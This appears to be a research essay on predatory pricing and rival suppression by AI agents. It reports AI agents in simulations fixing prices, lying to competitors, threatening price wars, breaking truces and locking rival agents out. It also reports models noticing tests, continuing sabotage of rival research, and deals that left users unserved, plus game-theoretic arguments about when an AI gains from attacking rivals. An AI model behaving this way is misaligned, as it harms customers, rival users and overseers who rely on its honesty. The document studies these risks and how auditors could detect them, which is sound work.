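*Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) uses a market that Selten described in 1965. Three firms sell the same product for four periods, and customers move only gradually toward the cheaper firms. Each firm has a demand level that starts at 1, and the quantity it sells is that level minus its price. If a firm charges less than the average of the three prices, its demand level rises by the difference, and if it charges more, the level falls by the difference.

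Pieroth and colleagues added exit to Selten's model, in which firms stayed in the market however badly they did. A firm whose demand level falls below its unit cost can no longer sell at a profit, so it leaves for good and the remaining firms take over its customers.

A simplified case shows why exit matters. Suppose the first firm has a unit cost of 0.51, and its two rivals each have a unit cost of 0.8 and charge 0.8. The first firm keeps one price for three periods and then chooses its best price for the fourth. If the rivals could not leave, its best price for the first three periods would be about 0.63, and it would earn 0.346 over the four periods. A price just under 0.60 would earn it 0.342, which is 0.004 less. If the rivals can leave, three periods at that lower price push each rival's demand level just below 0.8, so both leave. The first firm then earns 0.416 in the fourth period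 instead of 0.198, a gain of 0.218 that brings its total to 0.560.

Pieroth and colleagues let a neural network set each firm's prices and rewarded it only for that firm's total profit. The networks learned by playing against each other over 1,000 training rounds of 20,000 simulated games each. The first firm's unit cost took 60 values between 0.42 and 0.95, while its rivals' unit cost was always 0.8. Combining these 60 values with two learning algorithms, two assumptions about what firms could observe and five random starting points gave 1,200 training runs. The outcomes fell into four groups.

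| Outcome | First firm's cost compared with its rivals' | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Much lower | Both rivals |
| Predation | Lower, but by less | One rival |
| Competition | Similar | Nobody |
| Marginalization | Much higher | The first firm |

In one run with a cost of 0.51, the first firm began by charging little more than its cost. One rival had left the market by the third period, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices. Letting firms see each other's demand made no significant difference.

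The networks had come close to a Nash equilibrium, so these price cuts were not a mistake in training. Pieroth and colleagues searched for a better strategy for each firm and found none that would raise its profit by more than 0.032. Where the first firm had a large cost advantage, this was at most about 5 percent of the best profit it could make.

### Sacrifice, gain and welfare

Pieroth and colleagues measure the incentive to exclude by comparing a firm's profits with those it would earn in equilibrium if no firm could leave the market. The firm's sacrifice is the sum of its shortfalls before the first rival exits, and they subtract this from its gains afterwards. For example, a firm that earns 0.02 less in each of two periods and then 0.20 more in each of the next two scores 0.36. If no rival leaves, the score is zero.

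The first firm's score was highest when it drove out both rivals, and was still positive when it drove out one. The score resembles the Ordover–Willig test, but a firm can have a positive score without sacrificing anything if it gains the customers of a rival that another firm drove out. When one high-cost firm left, the other high-cost firm also had a positive score, so the score is better evidence that a firm gained from an exit than that it caused the exit.

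Total welfare, meaning buyers' gains plus firms' profits, sometimes rose when firms could leave. Buyers paid low prices at the start, and the firms that left were usually the less efficient ones. Buyers gained most when the cost difference was just large enough to force a rival out, because the survivors then had to cut their prices most. As the difference widened, exclusion became cheaper and high prices came sooner. But this market closes after four periods, so a firm that drives out a rival after the third has only one period to exploit buyers, and a longer monopoly could reverse the result.

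Some of the model's assumptions make exclusion easier than it would be in a real market. Rivals exit automatically and can't borrow, close temporarily or come back, and nobody new can enter. Selten's formula also exaggerates the reward for exclusion, because taking customers from a rival raises the highest price the winner can charge. In the simplified case, that price rises from 1 to 1.8.

The experiments also make exclusion harder by not letting any firm charge less than its own unit cost. A firm can therefore always match an equally efficient competitor's lowest price without losing money, which helps explain why firms with similar costs all survived. Networks that could sell at a loss might also learn to drive out equally efficient rivals, but these experiments don't test that.

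### Competing vending machines

A network trained in one simulated market learns only from the prices and profits it has seen. Agents built on language models can draw on prior knowledge of price wars and cartels, and they can write to each other. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. It goes bankrupt if it fails to pay a daily fee of $2 for more than ten days in a row.

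In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. According to TechFeed, the agents in the July 2026 round knew their competitors were AIs but saw only human names, not model names. They could complain to management about a competitor. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint received the same automated reply and had no effect.

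| Round in 2026 | Competitors | Collusion | Other conduct toward competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organized a cartel | Opus 4.6 steered competitors to expensive suppliers |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 agreed on prices and divided markets | Opus 4.8 threatened price wars |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused | Fable 5 planned to control a competitor's supplies |
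| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games | The three models broke 14 truces |
| September | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | None | Grok 4.7 lied to competitors |

In February, Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Inc. reports that the model also misled its competitors into buying from expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap suppliers secret, which is a way of raising rivals' costs.

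Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Fable 5 made a more ambitious plan of the same kind. It planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and then to dictate the competitor's prices. This is attractive in the numerical market because an incumbent that buys goods at 40 and resells them to its rival at 52 earns 576 from its own customers and 144 from its rival, a total of 720. It would earn only 450 in a cartel that split the monopoly profit evenly. But the rival will pay 52 only if it can't find a cheaper supplier, and vending agents can search the internet for one. Fable 5 finished behind both of its competitors in the Arena.

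Opus 4.8 used the threat of a price war to keep prices up. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes its message to a competitor that had cut prices, which said that Opus 4.8 and another agent had much deeper reserves and that the competitor "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". The threat follows the long-purse theory, but Opus 4.8 wanted the competitor to restore its prices, not leave the market. The British shipping cartels also combined agreements among members with threats against outsiders, so an agent that colludes may become more dangerous to a competitor that refuses to join.

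### Broken truces

In July, all three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) summarizes.

Suppose customers want 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. At the agreed price, each agent sells ten and earns $6.50 a day. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 30 and earns $19.20, a one-day gain of $12.70. If the others cut their prices to cost the next day and keep them there, Sol forgoes $6.50 a day from then on, and two days of this more than cancel the gain. Cheating is therefore most attractive when competitors are slow to notice or soon raise their prices again.

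The competitors lose sales, but Sol makes more profit at $2.14 than at $2.15 even if both competitors stay in business forever. Breaking the truce is therefore deceptive but not predatory, and it lowers the price customers pay. TechRepublic counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, which measures how unreliable these agents were as partners rather than how often they tried to eliminate a competitor.

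### How conduct changed between versions

Claude models' anticompetitive conduct rose and fell across releases. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed cartels and used their control of supplies to dictate competitors' prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found no instance of the other tactics. Fable 5 partly returned to them. Opus 5 took part in cartels in every Arena game, while its successor, Opus 5.5, took part in none.

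In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times across four Arena games and its solo runs, although it still lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without colluding and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. In July, when there were cartels, the winner finished with about $7,400. The models were different then, so the comparison does not prove that collusion was unprofitable, but GPT-6 Sol's results show that an agent did not need a cartel to do well.

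Small samples make some of the differences between models uncertain. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents in the Arena, which gave it more opportunities to collude, though a larger share of its emails proposed coordination.

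The agents may also behave differently when they know they are in a test. Andon Labs writes that Fable 5 seemed aware that its actions hurt nobody real and used this to excuse them. Suspicion can make an agent more cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the solo test in November 2026. The model remembered details from the published paper about the test, took a supplier's closure for a trap and placed only small orders.

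### Why agents collude more than they exclude

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

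This and the Arena rounds suggest that language-model agents collude more readily than they exclude competitors. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because exclusion is harder to detect. A cartel leaves emails that set a price, but an attempt to ruin a competitor with low prices can look like ordinary competition. Andon Labs counts the runs with cartels but gives no comparable count of attempts to bankrupt a competitor.

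There are still good reasons to expect the difference. In the numerical market, two firms that collude earn 450 each per period from the start. A firm that fights at a price of 35 loses 225 per period until its rival leaves, then earns 900 per period. If we ignore discounting, fighting beats colluding only if the market lasts more than 2.5 times as long as the price war. Even if the firms distrust each other so much that a cartel would collapse at once, leaving each with 400 per period, the market must still last more than 2.25 times as long as the war.

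The rules of Vending-Bench make a short price war unlikely. An agent that sold nothing and bought no stock could pay the $2 daily fee for 250 days from its initial $500, and would go bankrupt more than ten days later. A 260-day price war would be worthwhile only if the market lasted about 650 days, but the simulation ends after 365. The agents in Pieroth and colleagues' market can remove a rival in two or three of its four periods. They also cannot communicate, and some have a large cost advantage, which Anthropic's agents lacked. These differences in the rules could explain much of why Pieroth and colleagues' agents learned to exclude rivals while Anthropic's colluded.

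An agent's incentive to suppress rivals also depends on its goal. A cartel that raises everyone's profit by the same amount doesn't help an agent that cares only about finishing first, but making a rival pay 52 for supplies instead of 40 puts the incumbent at least 432 ahead. TechRepublic reports that Andon Labs told the agents in the July round to make more money than the other models. If so, it is not surprising that they made so many agreements and then broke them. An agent rewarded for market share or rank would have a stronger reason to suppress rivals than one rewarded for profit.

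Andon Labs scored both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on the money they made, so incentives do not explain why Opus 5 colluded in every game and Opus 5.5 in none. Opus 5.5 faced different competitors, but its repeated refusals suggest that training changed what it was willing to do. Models also decline to collude for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model, refused on ethical grounds, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse mainly when it expected a penalty. An agent like Opus 4.8 might start colluding or excluding competitors once it learned that nobody acted on complaints. Outside markets, Anthropic saw agents with incompatible tasks sabotage each other's work, so an agent that prefers to collude in pricing games may still be aggressive elsewhere.

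### Predation without a provable plan

Under the *AKZO* rule, the legality of a low price can depend on whether the firm planned to exclude rivals. A company that tells its software to maximize profit may have no such plan, and a trained network contains no written statement of intent that a court could read. The software can therefore drive out a rival without anyone being able to prove intent.

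Firms in Pieroth and colleagues' simulated market have no fixed costs, so their average variable cost equals their average total cost, and no firm may price below it. Every price in all 1,200 runs, including those that drove rivals out, would therefore pass the European and American cost tests, and evidence of intent would not change that.

American courts give intent little weight, so the more important question in the United States is whether software makes predation more profitable. Two law articles from 2023 argue that it can. Christopher Leslie, in *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, challenges the Chicago view that predation is irrational. Thomas Cheng and Julian Nowag, in *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion*, emphasize that software can charge different customers different prices, so a predator can offer discounts only where they hurt its rival. Such targeting would weaken McGee's objection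 that the larger firm loses more than its rival.

Language-model agents create a different difficulty because they often write down what they are doing. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". A court with access to such notes would have plenty of evidence of a plan, but it would have to decide whether to attribute the plan to a company that had only told its agent to make money. The company's defense would be much weaker if its staff had read the notes and left the agent running, or had chosen the model knowing that it behaved this way in tests.

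## Whether an AI system has reason to suppress other AI systems

Pricing agents compete because somebody scores them on profit. There is a more general argument that a capable AI system would have reason to suppress its rivals whatever its goal, with few exceptions. Suppression here means an action that uses up resources and is worthwhile only because it weakens or removes a rival. The premises are that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no opponents, and that a system ahead of its rivals may not stay ahead. If both are true, the leader should apparently remove its rivals while it still can.

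### Resources, power and opponents

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. It has reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would pay for books and tutors. If others already hold these resources, it has reason to take them by trade or by force, because nothing in its goal counts against theft. It also has reason to hurry, since whoever gets a resource first can keep others from using it. The robot needs no wish to dominate anyone to act this way, because it scores each action by the number of games it expects to win, and rivals for the same resources lower that number.

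Nick Bostrom stated the general idea, known as instrumental convergence, in 2012: some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, a system might be better able to achieve its goals without its rivals and still not remove them, so one would also have to show that it gave little weight to the harm.

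Thorstad doubts that developers will build such single-minded systems, partly because language models already understand moral reasons. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. But a model can recognize that an action is wrong and still take it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. In some cases, measurements of its internal activity indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressive.

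If nobody knows what goals an AI system will have, one can ask what it would do if its goals were random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that random goals produce biases toward certain choices, including those that leave less to chance. That bias would favor removing an unpredictable rival. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that such systems tend to choose power, meaning control over a wider range of outcomes. But he proves that without knowing more about the goals, one can't always say which of two options a system is more likely to choose.

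An example from Tarsney's proof can be adapted to rivals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. If a system removes its rival, it can rule out any one of them, and the other three become equally likely. If it works with the rival, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, which leaves one in six for each of the others. A system that dislikes only one outcome should remove the rival, because cooperation would leave a one-in-six chance of that outcome. A system that values only one outcome should cooperate, because its chance of success is then one in two instead of one in three.

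An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza would all go along with whatever any of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order. One agent's power limits another's only when they want different things and neither will give way. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is useful for most goals, so the premise about opponents has less formal support than the premise about resources. He thinks the whole argument is most predictive when a system has a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less predictive in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and nobody can expect to control everything.

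### When fighting early pays

Conflict uses up the resources agents are competing for, even when nobody intends harm. In an Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Suppose a leading system and its rival share resources that yield 100 a year for ten years. If they fight, the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, but the fight permanently destroys a fifth of the resources, so the winner gets 80 a year. The leader therefore expects 72 a year from fighting and the rival expects 8. If their relative strength never changed, both would prefer to fighting any peaceful division that gave the leader between 72 and 92 a year.

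Now suppose the rival will catch up after a year. Each system would then expect 40 a year from a fight, so the rival would not accept less than 40 a year. Even if the rival let the leader have all 100 in the first year, the leader could get at most 60 in each of the other nine years.

| Course of events | Leader's total over ten years | Rival's total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The leader attacks at once | 720 | 80 |
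| Peace, with the rival free to renegotiate | At most 640 | At least 360 |
| Peace, with a binding split of 75 to 25 | 750 | 250 |

Both systems would do better under the binding split than in a fight. But the rival would gain by breaking its promise once it had caught up, so the leader attacks. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained some wars between states this way. A temporary lead is therefore a reason to act early only if no agreement can bind the rival and the attack is likely to succeed. In this example, the leader can do better by keeping the peace if its chance of winning is below 80 percent.

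Supervision can remove the incentive even when the leader is sure to be much stronger than its rival. If the chance that people would notice the attack and shut the leader down were more than one in nine, attacking would be worth less than 640. Omohundro recommends laws and enforcement for this reason, comparing selfish AI systems to human sociopaths, whom society usually manages to restrain. He also recommends building systems with cooperative goals.

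A limited goal can remove the reason to attack as well as a cooperative one can. In the example, a system that needs only 40 a year to do its job is sure to get it peacefully, while attacking carries a 10 percent chance of total failure. Although the system might use extra resources to check that it had really succeeded, even a small risk of losing a fight should soon outweigh the value of another check, because each check is worth less than the one before.

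### Sacrifice and recoupment for an AI system

A firm measures both its sacrifice and its recoupment in money. An AI system's sacrifice is the progress toward its goal that it gives up, compared with the best course of action that leaves the rival in place. The sacrifice may include computing time and the trust of the people who give it access. The system recoups the sacrifice if removing the rival brings it at least as much progress later.

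Suppose two agents share a computer that can do 60 units of work an hour, and each gets half. Locking the other out takes an agent an hour, during which it does none of its own work. Afterwards it can do 60 units an hour instead of 30. In a four-hour session, it completes 180 units instead of 120. It gains nothing in a two-hour session, or in a four-hour session if the rival's operator restores access after the agent has had the computer to itself for an hour.

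Many agents run for one task and then stop, so they have little time to recoup losses from suppressing rivals, unless their goals concern what happens afterward. Similarly, a system rewarded only for results within one training episode will learn to suppress rivals only if doing so increases its reward within that episode, as it did for the networks in Pieroth and colleagues' four-period market. A system that has learned to suppress rivals might continue to do so in settings where it no longer benefits.

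### Threats and promises in code

In Rasmusen's entry game, the entrant ignores the threat of a price war because fighting would lower the incumbent's payoff by 50. An incumbent run by software might make the threat credible by publishing code that fights every entrant. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read one another's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where players normally do best by betraying each other.

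For the threat to be credible, the entrant must know that the published code is the code that will run, and that nobody can change it. Otherwise the incumbent's owner could gain 50 by editing the code after the rival entered. Even then, nobody can reliably predict everything a large neural network will do by reading the numbers that define it. A rival could run a copy and watch how it responded to entry, but the copy might behave differently if it recognized the test. Mythos 5 could identify tests in many cases when Anthropic asked it to.

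Readable code would make promises credible too. In the ten-year example, the leader would have no reason to attack if the rival could prove that it would permanently accept 25 a year. Omohundro suggests a more drastic settlement, in which a defeated system, to avoid destruction, accepts changes to its goals that preserve some of the original ones. If both systems could foresee the outcome of a fight, they might agree on such a change without fighting, much as McGee expected firms to merge instead of starting a price war. They would need a reliable way to change a system's goals and to verify the change.

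### Copies and their reputation

Anthropic writes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose", since no colleague remembers them and an operator can copy or reassign them at will. This is true of a single running copy but not of the model behind it. As in the pricing experiment, copies of one model tend to make similar choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their software project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time, even though they could communicate.

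A rival that has seen one copy fight or give way can therefore predict fairly well what another copy will do in a similar situation. In Kreps and Wilson's reputation model, an incumbent that accommodates one entrant encourages all later entrants to enter. Similarly, if one copy of a model gives way, rivals may be more willing to challenge every other copy of that version. A new version has to build its own reputation, since training can change a model's conduct as much as it did between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

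Copies of an AI model can share a reputation without sharing a goal. Suppose 20 copies each run one branch of Selten's chain store, each in a different town. A copy that fights a merchant entering its town loses 2, but if the fight deters a merchant in another town, the branch there gains 3. A copy scored only on its own town therefore has nothing to offset the loss. If the owner instead scores every copy on the chain's total, the same fight could gain up to 57 from the other 19 towns. An AI system is therefore more likely to fight to build a reputation when its copies work toward one common goal than when each serves a different customer.

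### Rivals that come back from storage

AI models are even easier to bring back than the bankrupt rival's plant in McGee's argument, because a developer that kept a copy of the file can restart the model as soon as it has a computer to run it on. In the numerical market, a one-period price war costs the incumbent 625 and the first period of monopoly afterwards is worth only 450, so the war would be unprofitable if the rival returned after that period. Omohundro expects AI systems to protect themselves by spreading copies across different places, which would make them even harder to remove.

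However, copying a model doesn't create the chips and electricity to run it. An AI system that wanted to exclude a rival for long would have to control something the rival's developer couldn't copy, such as computing power, customers or legal permission to operate. Raising rivals' costs is therefore likely to work better than disabling them.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents had incompatible tasks. Three copies of one Claude model worked from separate virtual machines on the same software, which ran on a fourth. One had to rewrite it in the programming language Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

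Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents interfered with each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force, when an agent ended the conflict by taking away the others' access.
- Passivity, when all but one agent refused to go on.
- Truce, when all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
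- No settlement within the four hours.

Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98 percent of Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce. In some of these, an agent locked the others out and later let them back in. An agent that cared only about its assigned task would have had no reason to do this after winning, so these reversals support Thorstad's point that an agent may decline to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. But a rival locked out for an hour may already have suffered damage, which the 98 percent figure doesn't count. Anthropic also warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

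In many truces, the agents apologized, removed their harmful programs and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which version of the software ran fastest, and the losers gave up their own assignments. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favor Rust. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the contest left two of the three users without what they had asked for. Like a cartel, a settlement between AI systems can suit its members better than the people they are supposed to serve.

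According to the same commentary, Anthropic created the conflict deliberately, gave the agents administrator rights and tested only its own models. The experiment therefore gives evidence about how such conflicts develop once they start, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

### Conflicting instructions and a motive to dominate

The agents suppressed their rivals in the sense used here, because time spent locking another agent out helped only by stopping that agent's work. Their reason came from the instructions. The software could end up in only one language, so each agent's success meant failure for the other two. If Anthropic had asked all three for Rust, they would have lost that reason, whereas a system with a motive to dominate would still have had one. Such a system would also have had little cause to ask for human help or give back access it had taken away.

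Whether a system locks out others because of conflicting instructions or because it seeks dominance matters mostly for the remedy. Operators can prevent conflicts between instructions by assigning the work centrally or by denying agents the power to lock each other out. Limits on access would also restrain a system that sought dominance, but clearer instructions would not change its aim. The two cases may look the same to the system that gets locked out. Like agents with conflicting instructions, Omohundro's chess robot has no motive to dominate. It is dangerous because its goal includes nothing that would restrain it.

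A better test of Omohundro's argument would give agents compatible tasks and too few resources. Something close to this happened by accident while Anthropic was using Mythos 5 internally. Several agents solving math problems were started in the same directory, where they shared files and a request limit. Many of them stopped other agents' programs and tried to keep their own from being stopped.

Solving a math problem doesn't normally require stopping others from solving one, so the incident suggests that shared resources can be enough to start a conflict. But some of the agents were probably defending their work after others interrupted it, and they wrongly blamed the interruptions on an automatic safeguard. Anthropic found only one such incident in its monitoring of internal use.

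Motive is also only one part of the risk. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiplied scores for motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. They found that the product correlated at 0.84 with 13 models' failure rates in simulations, some of which involved undermining other agents.

### Interference with the development of rival models

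A finished model is easy to restore from storage, so an AI system that wanted to hold back a rival might achieve more by interfering with research on the rival's next model. The Mythos 5 system card assesses the risk that a Claude model could undermine research at other developers with enough resources to train frontier models. The model would have the opportunity if those developers used it for important work.

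Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 is unlikely to have consistent goals that would lead it to suppress other AI systems, but thinks occasional attempts in unusual situations are plausible. Anthropic's terms of service and Fable 5's restriction on frontier development also limit the opportunities to do so. Anthropic relies less on monitoring here because it sees much less of what happens at other companies than of its own internal use, but it expects that those companies would probably notice steps toward serious harm.

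Anthropic puts the overall risk of serious harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions at "very low", but higher than before Mythos Preview. In a less reassuring result, outside testers gave Mythos 5 records of tasks in which it had supposedly already begun to compromise research, and it carried on more often than earlier models had. Anthropic doesn't regard this as actively dangerous, since the model had not chosen the first steps. The test measures how willing the model is to continue sabotage, and its willingness to start may be quite different.

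It is also unclear what Mythos 5 would gain from sabotage. It would risk its users' trust, while the benefit would go to Anthropic or later Claude models, so it would have a reason to attempt sabotage only if it valued their success. In Anthropic's tests, its models tended to view Anthropic and its leaders more favorably than other leading developers, but not strongly enough to suggest that they would undermine those developers' work. Anthropic describes its evidence on this as anecdotal and the tests as very lightweight, so the models should be tested more thoroughly before rival developers rely on them for research.

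## How suppression by an AI company or system could be detected

Suppression is worthwhile only because it hurts a rival, so detecting it requires working out what the company or AI system would have done if the rival could not be hurt. In an ordinary predation case, a court can only estimate this. With AI, investigators can also send a company's model the same request many times, or rerun a simulation in which the rival cannot be hurt.

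### Prices and the cost of serving a model

The legal cost tests compare a product's price with what it costs to supply. Prices for AI models are public. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. The cost of running a model is much harder to find out.

Suppose a server with eight AI chips rents for $32 an hour. If it generates 2 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $16, and a price of $40 per million is profitable. If it generates only half a million, the cost per million rises to $64, and the same price loses money. Hourly output depends on the size of the model, how many requests the server handles at once and how long it sits idle. Outsiders usually don't know these figures. They can rent the same chips and time an open-weight model, but they have to guess how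 much more computing a closed model needs.

Whether a price is below cost also depends on the company's contracts. A company that can't cancel its chip rental saves little more than electricity by generating fewer tokens, unless it could have let someone else use the chips. An authority with the power to demand records could settle most questions about cost. It would still have to ask whether the price made business sense even if the rival stayed in the market, because a firm can exclude a rival with a price above cost, or sell below cost to gain experience.

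### Matched requests

A company can also harm a rival by giving it worse service at the same price. To check for this, an auditor can send identical tasks from two accounts, one belonging to a competitor and the other to a customer with no competing product. The requests should go out at the same time with the same settings, and graders should not know which account received each answer.

Models give different answers to the same request, so some pairs will differ by chance. Suppose this happens in 10 percent of pairs, with each account doing better equally often. A restriction then makes the competitor fail on a further share of tasks, d. The total share of pairs with different results, D, is therefore 0.10 + d. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs approximately this many pairs:

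n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

| Drop in the competitor's success rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 60 |
| 10 percentage points | 155 |
| 5 percentage points | 470 |
| 2 percentage points | 2,350 |

These numbers are feasible, but they assume the auditor sends the kind of request the company restricts. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. An auditor who picked requests at random would need about 10,000 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request. One bad answer would not prove suppression, since about 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs would differ by chance.

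If the restriction lowered the success rate on affected requests by 40 percentage points, the average success rate over all traffic would fall by only 0.012 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small would take about 55 million pairs, but about 25 pairs would be enough if every request in the audit concerned the restricted work.

A small share of traffic can also hide a large effect on a few customers. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would affect about 30 percent of their requests.

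However, comparing accounts would not have exposed this restriction, because it depended on the subject of the request. A competitor and a neutral customer who both asked for help with a training system would both have received the weaker answer. The auditor would need a different comparison, such as between the new model's results and an older model's. Suppose the older model solves 60 percent of ordinary programming tasks and 60 percent of AI-development tasks. If the new model solves 80 percent of the ordinary tasks but still only 60 percent of the AI-development tasks, a restriction may be the cause, or the model may have improved unevenly.

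Individual users are unlikely to notice such a restriction. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one user describes being switched to the older Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the user would not have known about the switch without being notified. The post points out that users can't report wrongful restrictions they don't know about, so a hidden restriction could grow without outsiders noticing.

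Visible restrictions complicate an audit too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded a switch to the older model in a separate log, so testers had to search for the answers Fable 5 had not written. An auditor also has to decide how to score refusals. Exclusion depends on what the customer received, which an auditor can measure by counting refusals as failures, whereas leaving them out measures what the model can do.

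If 20 auditors each test an innocent company at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will find a difference. Auditors should publish their plans in advance and repeat any positive result with new tasks. A company that recognizes the test accounts could treat them better than real competitors, so an audit is more convincing if it uses accounts that competitors already have.

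### Disclosure, evaluators and whistleblowers

The public learned of Fable 5's restriction from Anthropic's own system card. A disclosure duty would make such disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill. A useful duty would cover which requests or customers trigger a restriction, how much it lowers performance, and how often it affects people it isn't aimed at. Reporting only the share of total traffic affected would not be enough, as the figures above show.

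If the company lets outside evaluators turn the restriction off, they can send the same request with and without it and measure its effect directly. Evaluators often have much less access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Mythos 5 before its release by connecting to it as a software developer would. It ran 38 difficult software tasks and received a small amount of additional information. In a statement quoted by Anthropic, METR wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer. METR was assessing the model's ability to automate research, but an evaluator looking for suppression would face the same limits.

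A whistleblower may know why the company adopted a policy, which no test of the system's answers can establish. A whistleblower can also tell an auditor which subject to ask about, so the auditor can test a few dozen requests instead of searching through millions. The results are evidence that doesn't depend on the whistleblower's honesty or on a correct reading of one internal message.

### Rerunning a simulation with a safe rival

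An investigator can test whether an AI agent is trying to remove a rival by running the agent in two simulations. In the first, the rival can go bankrupt or lose access. In the second, the rival competes just as hard but has guaranteed funding and access. If the agent sacrifices profit only in the first simulation, it is probably doing so to remove the rival.

Removing the rival is a less reliable test than making it invulnerable. In the numerical example used throughout, a firm charges 70 when it is alone and 60 when it shares the market. Removing the rival would therefore make ordinary competition look like a price cut aimed at the rival. Against an invulnerable rival the price would also be 60, so only a lower price, such as 35, would need explaining. Removing the rival is more useful for testing actions that have no competitive purpose, such as deleting files, because an agent that deletes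 the same files when it is alone was probably not attacking anyone.

The investigator also has to make sure that the agent responds to the change. A pricing network trained where rivals could fail may keep attacking a rival that cannot, so the investigator needs to retrain it in the second market. If the agent is a language model, the investigator can instead tell it that its rival has guaranteed funding, provided the model treats this as true.

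The sacrifice and the gain are the differences in the agent's profit between the two simulations. Suppose the agent earns 400 a period against an invulnerable rival, but against an ordinary one it loses 225 in the first period and then earns 900 in each of the next three. The sacrifice is 625 in the first period, and the gain is 1,500 over the next three.

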